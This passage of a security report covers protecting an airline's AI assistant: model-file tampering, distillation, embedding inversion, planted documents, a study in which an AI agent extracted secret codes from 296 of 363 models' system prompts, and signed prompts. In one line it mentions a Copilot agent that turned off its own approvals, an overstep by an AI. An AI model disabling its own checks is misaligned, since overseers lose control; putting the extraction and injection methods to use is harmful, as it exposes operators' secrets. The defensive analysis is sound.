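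The method also assumes that the model is much larger than any data that legitimately leaves the system. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and say that other controls are needed where the assumption fails. It fails for an airline's adapter, which is small enough to be leaked among ordinary replies within minutes, so the airline has to rely on access control and encryption instead.

RAND's experts hotly debated limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. Ten megabits per second carries roughly 300,000 tokens of plain text each second, which is plenty for a research team but probably far too little for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Training across several sites is even harder to do under such a limit,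 because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. The SL5 draft bars weight enclaves from connecting directly to one another and requires any data above the cap to be moved on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make such training infeasible.

### Files, signatures and changes in memory

Keeping weights secret doesn't protect an airline that loads a tampered model. The crudest kind of tampering hides malicious code in the model file without changing the weights. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format for saving objects, which can contain instructions that the computer carries out while opening the file. Opening a poisoned file can therefore give an attacker control of the machine before the model runs. Python's documentation warns users to open only pickle files they trust.

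PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, has a restricted loading mode meant to reject such instructions. It made this mode the default in version 2.6, in early 2025. A few months later, the project disclosed a flaw in earlier versions that let a file run code even in restricted mode.

The safetensors format, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, removes the need for this filtering. A safetensors file begins with a short description of each block of numbers, including its name, type, shape and position, and the rest is the numbers themselves, so the loader has nothing to execute. But a model usually comes with other files, sometimes including Python code that a developer can choose to run. Converting the weights to safetensors does not make that code safer. The format also cannot show whether someone has changed the numbers.

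A checksum can show whether a file has been changed. It is a short value calculated from the whole file, and with a modern method any change to the file gives a different value. The airline calculates the checksum of its download and compares it with the developer's. If the file and the developer's checksum come from the same website, an attacker who has broken into the site can replace both. A digital signature is stronger because the developer creates it with a private key that need not be on the website. The airline has to know which public key is the developer's, and should refuse to load any file that fails the check.

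A valid signature proves only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If the developer's training data taught the model to misbehave when it reads a certain phrase, the signature will still be valid. For its own fine-tuned model, the airline should record which base model and data it used, and test the result before signing it. It can then return to an earlier signed version if something goes wrong.

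Checking a file at loading time also misses changes made afterwards in memory. Computers often store a weight as 16 bits, some of which set its scale. Changing one of those bits can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, an attack on an Nvidia graphics card that let one program change bits in memory belonging to another program on the same card. In their tests, one changed bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

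Damage on that scale is easy to notice. A change that affected only certain questions would be harder to make and harder to find. Error-correcting memory repairs single changed bits, and Nvidia recommended turning it on, although doing so can slow a model by up to a tenth. The airline can also avoid sharing chips with strangers, regularly reload the weights from the signed file, and repeat a fixed set of test questions.

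The SL5 draft requires AI chips to accept only manufacturer-signed firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls them) and to run only signed programs. Anyone who can alter the firmware can turn off both memory isolation and attestation.

An altered model still could not get an improper refund past the airline's rule engine, though it could mislead passengers.

### Copying a model through its answers

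A rival can imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from one model and trains another to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a developer distills a competitor's model in violation of that company's terms.

A thief who steals the weights gets the exact model, with all its abilities, and can run it on suitable computers. Distillation trains a different model on the original's answers. The new model may match the original on the kinds of question its developer asked but fall behind elsewhere, and the developer still has to pay for training. Encryption, confidential computing and signed files do not prevent distillation, because it uses answers the original model normally sends to users. A data cap does little to prevent it either, since a 10-megabit-per-second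 connection can carry a billion tokens in under an hour.

RAND lists distillation separately from model extraction, which uses a model's answers to calculate the actual weights. Extraction has so far recovered only parts of commercial models. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues obtained one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models through the company's interface, for less than $20.

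Distillation has become a diplomatic issue. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying. He wrote in a memo that the groups used proxy accounts to avoid detection and used tricks to extract proprietary information from models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

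On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint warning about distillation campaigns that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused these companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. They object to the scale and purpose of these campaigns, which they call "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategies in a passage quoted by CyberScoop.

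That last claim is harder to establish than the copying itself. A provider can count suspicious requests in its records, but those records do not show how much the answers contributed to the rival's finished model compared with the rival's own data and research.

Providers can limit how many questions each account may ask, a measure that RAND includes in SL3, and look for accounts that behave alike. Proxy accounts weaken such limits, since 10,000 accounts limited to 1,000 questions a day can together ask ten million. Strict limits also inconvenience large customers, whose ordinary use can look much like an attempt to collect the model's answers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plans would worry Chinese laboratories much.

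A developer can also avoid the provider by buying conversations that other people have had with the model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this much harder to stop than direct collection. The original user may have been an ordinary paying customer, so the provider would see nothing unusual in its records.

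## Recovering text from stored embeddings

Anyone who obtains the embeddings of the documents that a hybrid system searches can often reconstruct much of the text, a process researchers call embedding inversion. Measures that protect a model's weights do not protect these embeddings. Some companies send the embeddings to an outside hosting service and keep the text to themselves because they assume the embeddings reveal nothing about it.

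The airline's help pages are public, so the airline would lose little if someone reconstructed them. Embeddings of past complaints or of staff notes about passengers are more sensitive. If the database holds the original text beside each embedding, a thief can just read the text. Inversion matters when a company has kept only the embeddings, or has guarded the text more carefully than the embeddings.

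### How embedding search works

An encoder, which is a model that produces embeddings, turns each passage into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The database stores the vector with an identifier that points to the passage. When a passenger asks a question, the same encoder turns it into a vector, and the database looks for stored vectors that point in a similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

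cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the vector, √(a₁² + a₂² + …). A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers. It turns "Can I get my money back?" into (3, 4, 0), a passage about refunds into (4, 3, 0) and a passage about baggage into (0, 3, 4). All three vectors have length 5, so the similarities to the question are:

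refunds: (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) ÷ 25 = 0.96

baggage: (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) ÷ 25 = 0.48

The system gives the refund passage to the language model. Encoders often produce vectors of 768 to 1,536 numbers. Large databases keep an index, often a graph that links each vector to its near neighbours, so that a search can skip most of the collection.

### Guessing and correcting

An attacker with access to the same encoder can check a guess at the original text by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen vector, even though the encoder can't simply be run backwards. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduces Vec2Text, a method based on this idea. One model makes a first guess from the vector. A second model takes this guess and how far its embedding is from the target, revises the text, and repeats the process. In one example, the first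 guess had a painter's name right but the wrong year and town of birth, and the fourth guess matched the original text exactly.

In tests on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words, Vec2Text's first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, it recovered 41% of the passages exactly, or 92% when it kept several candidate texts at each round. With an encoder that OpenAI sold at the time, it recovered 61% of 32-token web passages exactly, but only 8% when the passages averaged 81 tokens.

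Longer text is harder to recover, probably because the vector stays the same size however much text it represents. *Rep2Text* (2025) reports a similar decline when recovering text from a language model's internal state, which is not a search embedding. A score for shared words fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and 256, while the topic was recovered much better.

An inexact reconstruction can still do harm. Morris and colleagues reconstructed 32-token clinical notes containing invented patient names from their embeddings. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the full names.

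The attacker needs the vectors, access to the encoder that made them, and millions of example texts for training. None of this is very hard to get, because many companies use the same few commercial encoders, and embedding five million 70-token documents cost $35 at 2023 prices.

### Translating between encoders

An attacker may not know which encoder a company used. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several ways of reconstructing text and finds that all of them need either the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither. The attacker has a large collection of stolen vectors, a different encoder, and a general idea of the original texts, such as that they are in English.

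The vec2vec method relies on different encoders arranging meanings in similar patterns. It learns to map one encoder's vectors to another's without seeing any text embedded by both. An attacker can use it to translate stolen vectors into the space of an encoder they can use, then apply existing inversion methods.

This method works much better when the attacker has stolen more vectors. For one pair of encoders, 92% of translated vectors landed closest to the right counterpart, out of 8,192, when the attacker had a million vectors to learn from. That fell to 81% with 50,000 vectors and 1% with 10,000. An airline with only a few thousand embedded complaints would therefore be a poor target for this method, at least if the attacker didn't know which encoder it used.

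The recovered text was also much rougher than Vec2Text's. For the best pair of encoders, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed some information from 80% of 50 company emails, though this could be as little as that an email concerned an expense report. The translators were trained on 64-token passages, and the main experiments do not measure how recovery changes with length.

Vec2vec often failed to train properly, so Jha and colleagues chose the best of several attempts. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) also found it unstable, but reports two newer methods that aligned every tested pair of encoders almost perfectly on average. These methods make translating the embeddings more reliable, but they do not improve the text reconstruction that follows.

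### Attacks from 2026

Work in 2026 has reduced the preparation an attacker needs and extended the older Vec2Text attack to newer encoders. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no training because it uses an ordinary language model to propose words and the encoder to check them. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents a method that fills in all the words of a text at once and refines them over eight passes. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applies Vec2Text to current encoders from OpenAI and Mistral. Training took about 60 hours on five graphics cards for each encoder.

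| Work | What the attacker needs besides the vector | Length of text | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The same encoder, with about 2,180 queries per text | Up to 32 tokens | Partial text, scoring 26 to 38 out of 100 for shared words on web passages |
| Xiao | About two million texts embedded by the same encoder, but no queries during the attack | 32 tokens | 75% to 81% of tokens |
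| Elaasar and Lopes | The same encoder, and 8.8 million passages for training | 60 to 80 characters | 10% to 47% of texts exactly, with OpenAI's encoder |

The last column uses three different measures, so its figures can't be used to rank the attacks. Xiao's 81% is the share of tokens recovered correctly. If errors were independent, an attack with that accuracy would recover a 32-token passage perfectly only about 0.1% of the time, though real errors probably cluster. Kim and colleagues beat Vec2Text easily, but they had given it only 1,000 training examples instead of millions. Their result shows what an attacker can do without preparation.

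Elaasar and Lopes's 47% recovery rate does not show that newer encoders are safer than those of 2023, because they allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate at a time. The 47% is for health questions, many of which may start with the same few words. Recovery was 24.5% for general instructions and 14.4% for Wikipedia text.

These three studies provide little evidence about longer passages. In the newer *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran Vec2Text on unprotected embeddings as a comparison. Vec2Text's BLEU score, which measures matching runs of words on a scale up to 100, was 63 in the main test but 10 on news items averaging 61 tokens. The test cut the output off at 32 tokens, which explains part of the drop.

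### What defences cost in search quality

#### Access control for each customer

If a software company runs assistants for several airlines on one database, each search should cover only one airline's vectors. Records about individual passengers need the same separation. This filtering removes only results the person should not see, so it need not make the remaining results worse. As with the refund rule, the customer's identity has to come from the sign-in service, not the model.

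Products that store embeddings restrict access to them in several ways, from a separate area for each customer to permissions on individual rows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that permissions on the original text do not cover its embeddings, which need their own. It also advises companies to separately secure the list that connects embeddings to documents.

#### Encryption at rest

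Encrypting the stored files does not change the search results either, because the database decrypts the vectors before comparing them. As with model weights, encryption protects the vectors if the disk is stolen, but not from an intruder who controls the running server.

According to *Ghost Vectors* (2026), some databases mark a vector as deleted but leave it in the index, where an attacker can still invert it. A passenger's complaint could therefore remain recoverable after she asks for it to be erased. The paper proposes encrypting vectors with a key that the system regularly replaces and destroys. Rebuilding the index also removes the deleted vectors.

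#### Encryption that still permits search

A company that does not trust its hosting service needs to hide the vectors even while the service searches them. Homomorphic encryption makes this possible by allowing calculations on encrypted numbers. The ranking can stay nearly the same, but the calculations take much longer. The encryption also does not hide the routes that searches take through the index. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for document search, describes an attack in which the service watches these routes and can work out how the documents are related without reading a vector.

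A less demanding defense applies the same secret rotation to every vector. This preserves the angles between vectors, so search quality does not fall. *Ghost Vectors* tested a rotation on 500 embeddings using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording is recovered in the right order. The score fell from 0.207 to 0.073, but rose to 0.215 once the attacker took the secret from the server's settings and reversed the rotation.

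Even the initial drop is weak evidence of protection. *Protection Is Not One Event* points out that low recovery shows little unless the attack worked well on unprotected data, and the unprotected score of 0.207 is already low. *SHARD* (2026) adds that attacks that align one encoder's embedding space with another's weaken any defence that relies only on a secret orientation.

Some designs multiply the vectors by a secret number instead. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) dismisses this because an attacker can rescale every vector to the same length. In the worked example, doubling the refund vector to (8, 6, 0) leaves its similarity at 0.96.

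*Transform Before You Query* (2025) reported better results with a more elaborate transformation. It cut ROUGE-L to 16–30% of its original level, while the share of correct results among the first 300 fell by only about 1%. The test used Vec2Text as the attack, so a method built to undo the transformation might recover more text.

#### Added noise

A company can also add a small random amount to every number in a vector. Morris and colleagues measured how this affects search and text recovery. They scored search with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

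| Noise level | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Recovery by Vec2Text (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise to the embeddings at a level of 0.01 lowers search quality by 2% and prevents the attack from recovering most of the text it otherwise would. Ten times more noise makes the search useless.

Adding noise to embeddings protects them less against an attacker who expects it. Wang and colleagues used only noisy vectors to train a model that removes the noise before inversion. At a noise level of 0.01, their attack reached a BLEU score of 49, compared with 19 for Vec2Text retrained on noisy vectors and 63 for Vec2Text without noise. The attacker needs to know the noise level, but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times.

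Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that noise does not adequately stop their attack. With the most noise they tested, ROUGE-L fell from about 26 to 14 out of 100. They did not measure search quality, so it is unclear from their test whether a company could add that much noise without making search much worse.

Access control and encryption at rest are the obvious first defenses, since neither has to make search worse. Adding noise to embeddings can give some protection against a thief who isn't prepared for it, but it does not make them safe to publish. Morris and colleagues recommend guarding embeddings as carefully as the text itself.

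None of these methods for hiding vectors controls what happens after a search. If the system retrieves another passenger's complaint, the language model can quote it word for word.

### Planting a document

An attacker can also exploit embedding search by adding a document that the system will retrieve, which doesn't require reading any vectors. If the airline lets partner hotels contribute help pages, a dishonest partner could write one that closely resembles a common question about refunds. If that page's embedding were (3, 4, 0), it would score 1.00 against the question in the worked example and rank above the genuine passage, which scores 0.96. The page could state false refund terms or contain an indirect prompt injection.

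Planting a page damages integrity rather than confidentiality. Encrypting the vectors does not prevent it, because the system embeds and encrypts the planted page like any other. The airline has to control who can add documents, record where each one came from, and review changes before they enter the index.

Someone with permission to write vectors can also use the database to smuggle out stolen data. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) hides information in small changes to embeddings. With the smallest changes tested, the altered vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the originals. A detector scored 0.796 at telling them apart from normal vectors, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

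### Embeddings as input to a model server

Some software for running language models accepts embeddings in place of written prompts. These embeddings usually contain one vector per token rather than one for a whole passage. The main danger is to the server that loads them.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program of this kind, had a serious flaw from version 0.10.2 until version 0.11.1. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that vLLM loaded users' embeddings without checking them properly. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* adds that PyTorch had recently turned off a relevant safety check by default. A malformed input could corrupt the server's memory and crash it, or possibly let an attacker run code there and steal the model's weights.

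OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the vulnerability's severity at 8.8 out of 10. An attacker needs only basic access and no help from another user. Three days after publication, the public record listed no known exploitation.

Version 0.11.1 turned the feature off by default but did not fix the underlying fault, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a January notice about further protection in vLLM. An attacker could still crash any server whose operator had turned the feature back on. An airline whose passengers only type messages has no reason to turn it on.

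## A leak test of 363 models, and where to keep secrets and configuration

A model can leak its system prompt by repeating it, whereas an attacker who steals an embedding has to turn it back into text. In a project named Nevan, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini tried to get a secret out of the system prompts of 363 models and succeeded with 296, or 82% (*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 2026).

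### How the test worked

The models came from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. The researchers removed duplicates and finalized the list on 6 October 2026. They gave every model the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, even through translations, riddles or games. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a human researcher, then wrote to each model as an ordinary user and tried to get the code. A leak counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply. The test software hid the code from the agent, so the agent could not carry it from one conversation to another.

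Each model left the queue as soon as it leaked, so later techniques faced only the models that had held out.

| Stage or outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Leaked to techniques chosen in advance | 234 |
| Leaked to techniques from the research literature | 2 |
| Leaked while the agent worked alone for about five and a half hours | 59 |
| Leaked while the researcher steered the agent through the rest | 1 |
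| Had not leaked when the test ended (pending) | 50 |
| Could not take part in a text conversation (discarded) | 17 |

Most of the successful requests asked the model to do an ordinary task with its instructions, such as translating or rewording them, without openly demanding the code. The model's output then included the code along with the rest of the instructions. A large share of the leaks involved French, but the agent tried French first, so this does not show that French works better than other languages.

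### What the 82% means

The figure is the share of models that leaked at least once, not the chance that a conversation produces a leak. Suppose a model gives up the code in 2% of conversations. Over 50 independent conversations, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

That model would probably be in the same column as one that leaks every time. Many of the 296 were clearly much weaker, since 116 leaked in reply to a single message using the first technique the agent tried. But the researchers did not repeat their attempts systematically, so nobody can calculate a leak rate for any of these models.

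The agent attacked the 50 pending models far more than the rest. In the last stage it held about 2,700 conversations and obtained only one more code. Even so, the models that didn't leak might still do so under techniques the agent didn't try. About half of the 50 were OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and roughly three-quarters came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Earlier models from the same companies did leak, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. An airline is probably safer than the 82% figure suggests if it uses a current leading model, but it may not be if it picks a cheap older one for its support chat.

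The secret in the test was a random code, and the prompt did not say what it was for. A model might be less likely to leak the same characters if the prompt called them a payment password. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did not test this, and they warn against assuming that a model that leaked the code would also leak credit-card numbers.

The test counts only exact copies, so it misses partial leaks. One of the 50 pending models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, behaved in a way that might let an attacker extract the code indirectly. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026), which covers 46 protected prompts and seven model families, models often revealed their policies or a prompt's structure without revealing the whole prompt. Rewording the prompts to protect them better reduced leaks substantially in commercial models but much less in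 LLaMA-3-8B, a small open-weight model.

#### The 92% found in custom GPTs

An earlier study reported an even higher leak rate. OpenAI lets people build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and publish them in a store. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) collected 14,904 custom GPTs and reported that 92.2% leaked their instructions.

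| | Zoppi Serpa and colleagues | Ogundoyin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they tested | Models from many companies | Applications built on OpenAI's models |
| What they tried to obtain | A random code, which the prompt ordered the model to protect | Whatever instructions the creator had written |
| How they tried | Many techniques, revised after each failure | One fixed, automated prompt |
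| What counted as a leak | An exact copy of the code | A yes-or-no verdict on the reply |

The difference between 82% and 92% therefore does not show that custom GPTs leak more than other applications. One fixed prompt probably worked so often because many creators had never told their GPT to keep anything private. When the researchers asked some of the GPTs which OpenAI model they were built on, those that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, which are now old models.

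The 92.2% leak rate may also rest on fewer than 14,904 tests. The paper's counts for each category of GPT add up to 4,318 leaks among roughly 4,650 GPTs. That is 92.9%, the figure in the body of the paper, while 92.2% appears in the abstract. A sample of 4,650 is still large, and the correction hardly changes the result.

### Keeping credentials out of the prompt

The two studies show that telling a model to keep information secret is a poor way to protect it, but they don't estimate how likely an airline's own assistant is to leak. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that strangers have extracted and published the prompts of more than 30 commercial AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit.

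OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It adds that an attacker can work out many of the rules by using the application and watching what it refuses. If a customer can exceed a spending limit because she has learned what it is, the application is missing a check, and hiding the limit would not fix that.

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new list of risks that renamed this risk "hidden context exposure". According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new name covers anything the model reads that users are not supposed to see. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives tool descriptions and policy information as examples. Moving a password from the system prompt to the refund tool's description would not protect it, because the model reads both.

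The airline's refund tool needs a credential for the payment system. A careless developer might put it in the system prompt and have the model copy it into each tool call. A passenger who talked the model into revealing the prompt could then use the credential to send refund requests to the payment company without going through the rule engine. OWASP describes almost the same scenario.

The credential belongs with the tool instead:

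```
Model         asks for a refund, giving a booking reference and an amount
Rule engine   checks the request against the sign-in and booking records
Refund tool   gets the payment credential from a secret store
              sends the refund to the payment company
              returns "refunded" or a plain error message
```

A secret store is a service that holds credentials and releases each one only to the programs that need it. Here it releases the payment credential only to the refund tool. The model never receives the credential, so no prompt can make the model reveal it. An attacker can still try to make the model request an undeserved refund, which is why the rule engine comes first.

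The developer also has to keep the credential out of the tool's output, because the model reads whatever the tool returns. Some software prints the whole failed request in its error messages, including the credential. Logs that an assistant can search can expose it in the same way. If the system runs code written by the model, that code should not share a process with the refund tool, because it could read the credential from memory.

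### Encrypting the configuration

A hybrid system has other settings that outsiders should not read, such as fraud thresholds and the addresses of internal services, which are usually kept in a configuration file. Singh and colleagues class prompt leaks and configuration leaks as the same type of software weakness, the exposure of sensitive information. But configuration is easier to protect because most of it never has to pass through the model.

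Files spread easily. Copies end up in backups, on developers' laptops and in code repositories, and a thief who finds one should not be able to read it. The usual method is envelope encryption, which uses one key for the file and another key to protect the first:

1. The airline's release process, the software that puts new versions into service, creates a random data key and encrypts the configuration file with it.
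2. It sends the data key to a key service, which encrypts it with a master key. The master key never leaves the service.
3. The release process stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted file and erases the readable data key.
4. When the refund tool starts, it proves its identity to the key service and asks it to decrypt the data key.
5. The key service checks that the refund tool has permission, records the request and returns the data key.
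6. The refund tool decrypts the configuration in memory and never writes the readable version to disk.

A stolen backup then contains only an encrypted file and an encrypted key. Cylance also encrypted its model, but the key was in the product. With envelope encryption, the attacker has to request decryption from a key service that can deny the request, and the record of requests may reveal the attempt. But the refund tool cannot restart while the key service is down. An airline can run several copies of the service, but it should not keep a readable copy of the file for emergencies, since a thief could take that copy instead.

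Encrypting a system prompt doesn't stop the model from leaking it. The airline can store the prompt in the encrypted file, but the program has to decrypt it before the model can read it, and the model can then repeat it to a passenger.

### Secrecy and integrity

Hiding a file's contents does not always prevent someone from changing them. A toy cipher shows why. It adds a secret digit to each digit of a number and keeps only the last digit of each sum. Suppose the daily refund cap is 500 and the secret digits are 7, 2 and 9:

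| | First digit | Second digit | Third digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund cap | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret digits | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Encrypted cap | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Encrypted cap after tampering | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Cap after decryption | 9 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who knew that the cap was 500 added 4 to the first encrypted digit, and the refund tool now reads a cap of 900. The attacker never learned the secret digits. Some real encryption methods have the same weakness if developers use them alone.

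Authenticated encryption fixes this. It encrypts the file and uses the secret key to calculate a short tag from the result. The refund tool recalculates the tag before it uses any setting, and rejects the file if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key has practically no chance of producing a matching tag for an altered file. The calculation can also include a readable label, such as "refund tool, live system", so that the tool rejects a valid file swapped in from the airline's test system.

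The refund tool needs the key to decrypt the file, but anyone who holds the key can still create a valid file. A digital signature, like the one on a model file, separates creating a valid file from checking it, because the release process keeps the private key and the refund tool has only the public one.

| Method | Hides the contents | Who can make a file that passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption alone | Yes | No reliable check |
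| Authenticated encryption | Yes | Anyone with the data key |
| Signature alone | No | Only the holder of the private key |
| Authenticated encryption and a signature | Yes | Only someone with both keys |

If last year's refund cap was higher, an attacker might replace the current signed settings file with last year's, which still has a valid signature. The release process should therefore put a version number inside each signed file, and the refund tool should refuse any file with a lower number than the latest it has accepted. The tool has to store that number where the attacker cannot reset it. To restore old settings, an operator can publish them again under a new number.

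When a check fails, the refund tool should fail closed. If it is running, it can keep using the last valid settings in memory and alert someone. At startup, it should refuse to issue refunds, because the built-in defaults might be looser than the real settings.

#### Changing keys

Key rotation means replacing keys, either on a schedule or after a suspected theft. The steps the airline has to take depend on which key it replaces.

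Introducing a new master key takes little work, because the key service only has to decrypt each small data key and encrypt it again, leaving the files unchanged. Replacing a data key means encrypting the file again. Neither step helps if a thief has already read the payment credential, because the credential is still valid. The airline then has to get a new one from the payment company and cancel the old one. In a routine change, it can avoid interrupting refunds by giving the refund tool the new credential first and cancelling the old one once nothing uses it. After a theft, it should cancel the old credential at once, even if refunds stop for an hour.

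Signing keys need a similar overlap. In a routine change, the refund tool accepts signatures from both the old and new keys until the airline has re-signed every file with the new one. If someone has stolen the old private key, the airline has to stop accepting its signatures immediately and re-sign its genuine files with a new key.

Rotation also cannot protect a file that a thief has already copied, because anyone with the old file and its old data key can still read it. Regularly changing the stored secrets limits the damage mainly by making the stolen contents out of date.

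#### An attacker inside the program

These measures protect files from people outside the running program, but an attacker who takes over the refund tool can read the decrypted settings in memory or request the data key from the key service. The service returns the key because the request comes from a program with permission. Model weights are exposed in the same way while a chip is using them.

Encryption also doesn't protect configuration from a program that is allowed to rewrite it. If the refund tool could encrypt and sign new settings, an attacker who controlled it could raise the refund cap and produce a valid file. The Copilot agent that turned off its own approvals had similar control over its settings.

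The airline should therefore let the refund tool read the configuration but not change it, and keep the private signing key in the release process. A second person should approve changes to important settings. The payment company can also enforce its own daily limit on refunds, which would still apply even if the attacker controlled all of the airline's systems.

### Cryptographically signed prompts

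If signatures can protect a configuration file, they might also protect the instructions that pass between a user, a model and its tools. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose "authenticated prompts". Each contains an instruction, a list of what it permits, a link to the instruction that led to it, and a signature over all of these. One of the two researchers works for MACAW Security, and the design extends that company's product.

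Suppose a passenger asks the airline's assistant to sort out a cancelled trip. The assistant passes part of the job to a second agent, which looks up hotel refunds. The second agent's instruction inherits its permissions from the first:

allowed(new) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(company)

denied(new) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(company)

The symbol ∩ means the items that appear on every list, and ∪ means the items that appear on at least one. If the passenger's request permits access only to her own bookings, the hotel agent cannot gain access to anyone else's, no matter how many steps later it acts. Rajagopalan and Rao's proof of this is short because taking the overlap of two lists can never add anything. Ordinary code checks the signature and permissions before each tool runs and refuses the call if a check fails.

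They protect the agent's memory with a hash chain, a linked series of fingerprints like the checksum of a model file. After each step, the system calculates a new fingerprint H′ from the previous one, H, together with the signed request and the result:

H′ = hash(H, signature, result)

If someone later inserts a false line into the history, such as a claim that the user is an administrator, the fingerprints no longer match. Each request also carries a sequence number, so an attacker cannot record a valid request and resend it.

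#### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows where text came from, not whether it is safe to obey. If the passenger forwards a hotel receipt containing an attacker's hidden instruction, the tool that reads the receipt signs the instruction as part of its output. The signature is genuine because the receipt does contain those words, and the hash chain then protects them from alteration along with everything else.

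The model still reads that sentence the same way as the rest of its input. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes changing the model so that it receives the source of each piece of text as a separate signal. With authenticated prompts, the protection comes from code that checks permissions afterwards. The hidden instruction cannot open another passenger's booking, but it could still get the agent to cancel a hotel room that this passenger is allowed to cancel.

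Rajagopalan and Rao also write that the hash chain prevents attackers from stealing credentials held in the agent's memory. This is wrong because a hash chain detects changes but doesn't hide anything. A model could repeat a credential to a user without altering the history, much as 296 models repeated the code in the Nevan test.

They acknowledge that the design enforces any policy it is given, even a bad one. Their examples deny access to anything with "credential" in its name, so they would not protect a password in a file called "notes".

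#### The claim of 100% detection

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack, with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. The test covered 24 attack variants in six categories, which they describe as exhaustive. The system's designers chose the variants, and nobody revised the attacks after seeing the defence. Even if the 24 had been a random sample of real attacks, a system that misses 12% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching them all. Two lists in the paper also differ on what some of the variants were.

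Five of the variants reword a forbidden request so that it looks harmless, and the system relies on a language model, not cryptography, to detect that the request has drifted from what the user wanted. The paper calls this layer advisory. For one of the five, it credits the detection to a vote among three models, which it lists elsewhere as future work. The claim of no false positives is even harder to judge, because the paper doesn't say how many harmless requests were in the test.

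*Prompt Fencing* (2025) had already proposed signing the parts of a prompt, and *A2AS* (2025) had proposed attaching hashes to prompts so that software could reject altered ones. The 2026 design is more distinctive in how it reduces permissions as one agent hands work to another.

An airline with one assistant and one refund tool would gain little from it, because the rule engine already checks each refund against the sign-in service and the booking records. The airline would gain more if the assistant passed work to agents run by hotels and car-hire firms, since each firm would need proof of what the passenger had authorised.

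## Screening prompts with intent classifiers and sanitisation

An intent classifier looks for an attacker's instructions in a text, and prompt sanitisation tries to neutralise them before the model reads them. Signed texts can need this screening too, because a signature shows who sent a text, but a hotel receipt with a genuine signature can still contain an attacker's instruction. Developers can add either method to an existing system without changing the main model. Both methods make mistakes, and the harm from these mistakes depends on how rare attacks are and how often an attacker can try again.

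### From a message to a decision

Developers train a classifier on texts that people have labelled harmless or hostile. The program turns each text into numbers, called features, and adds them up, multiplying each feature x by a weight w:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

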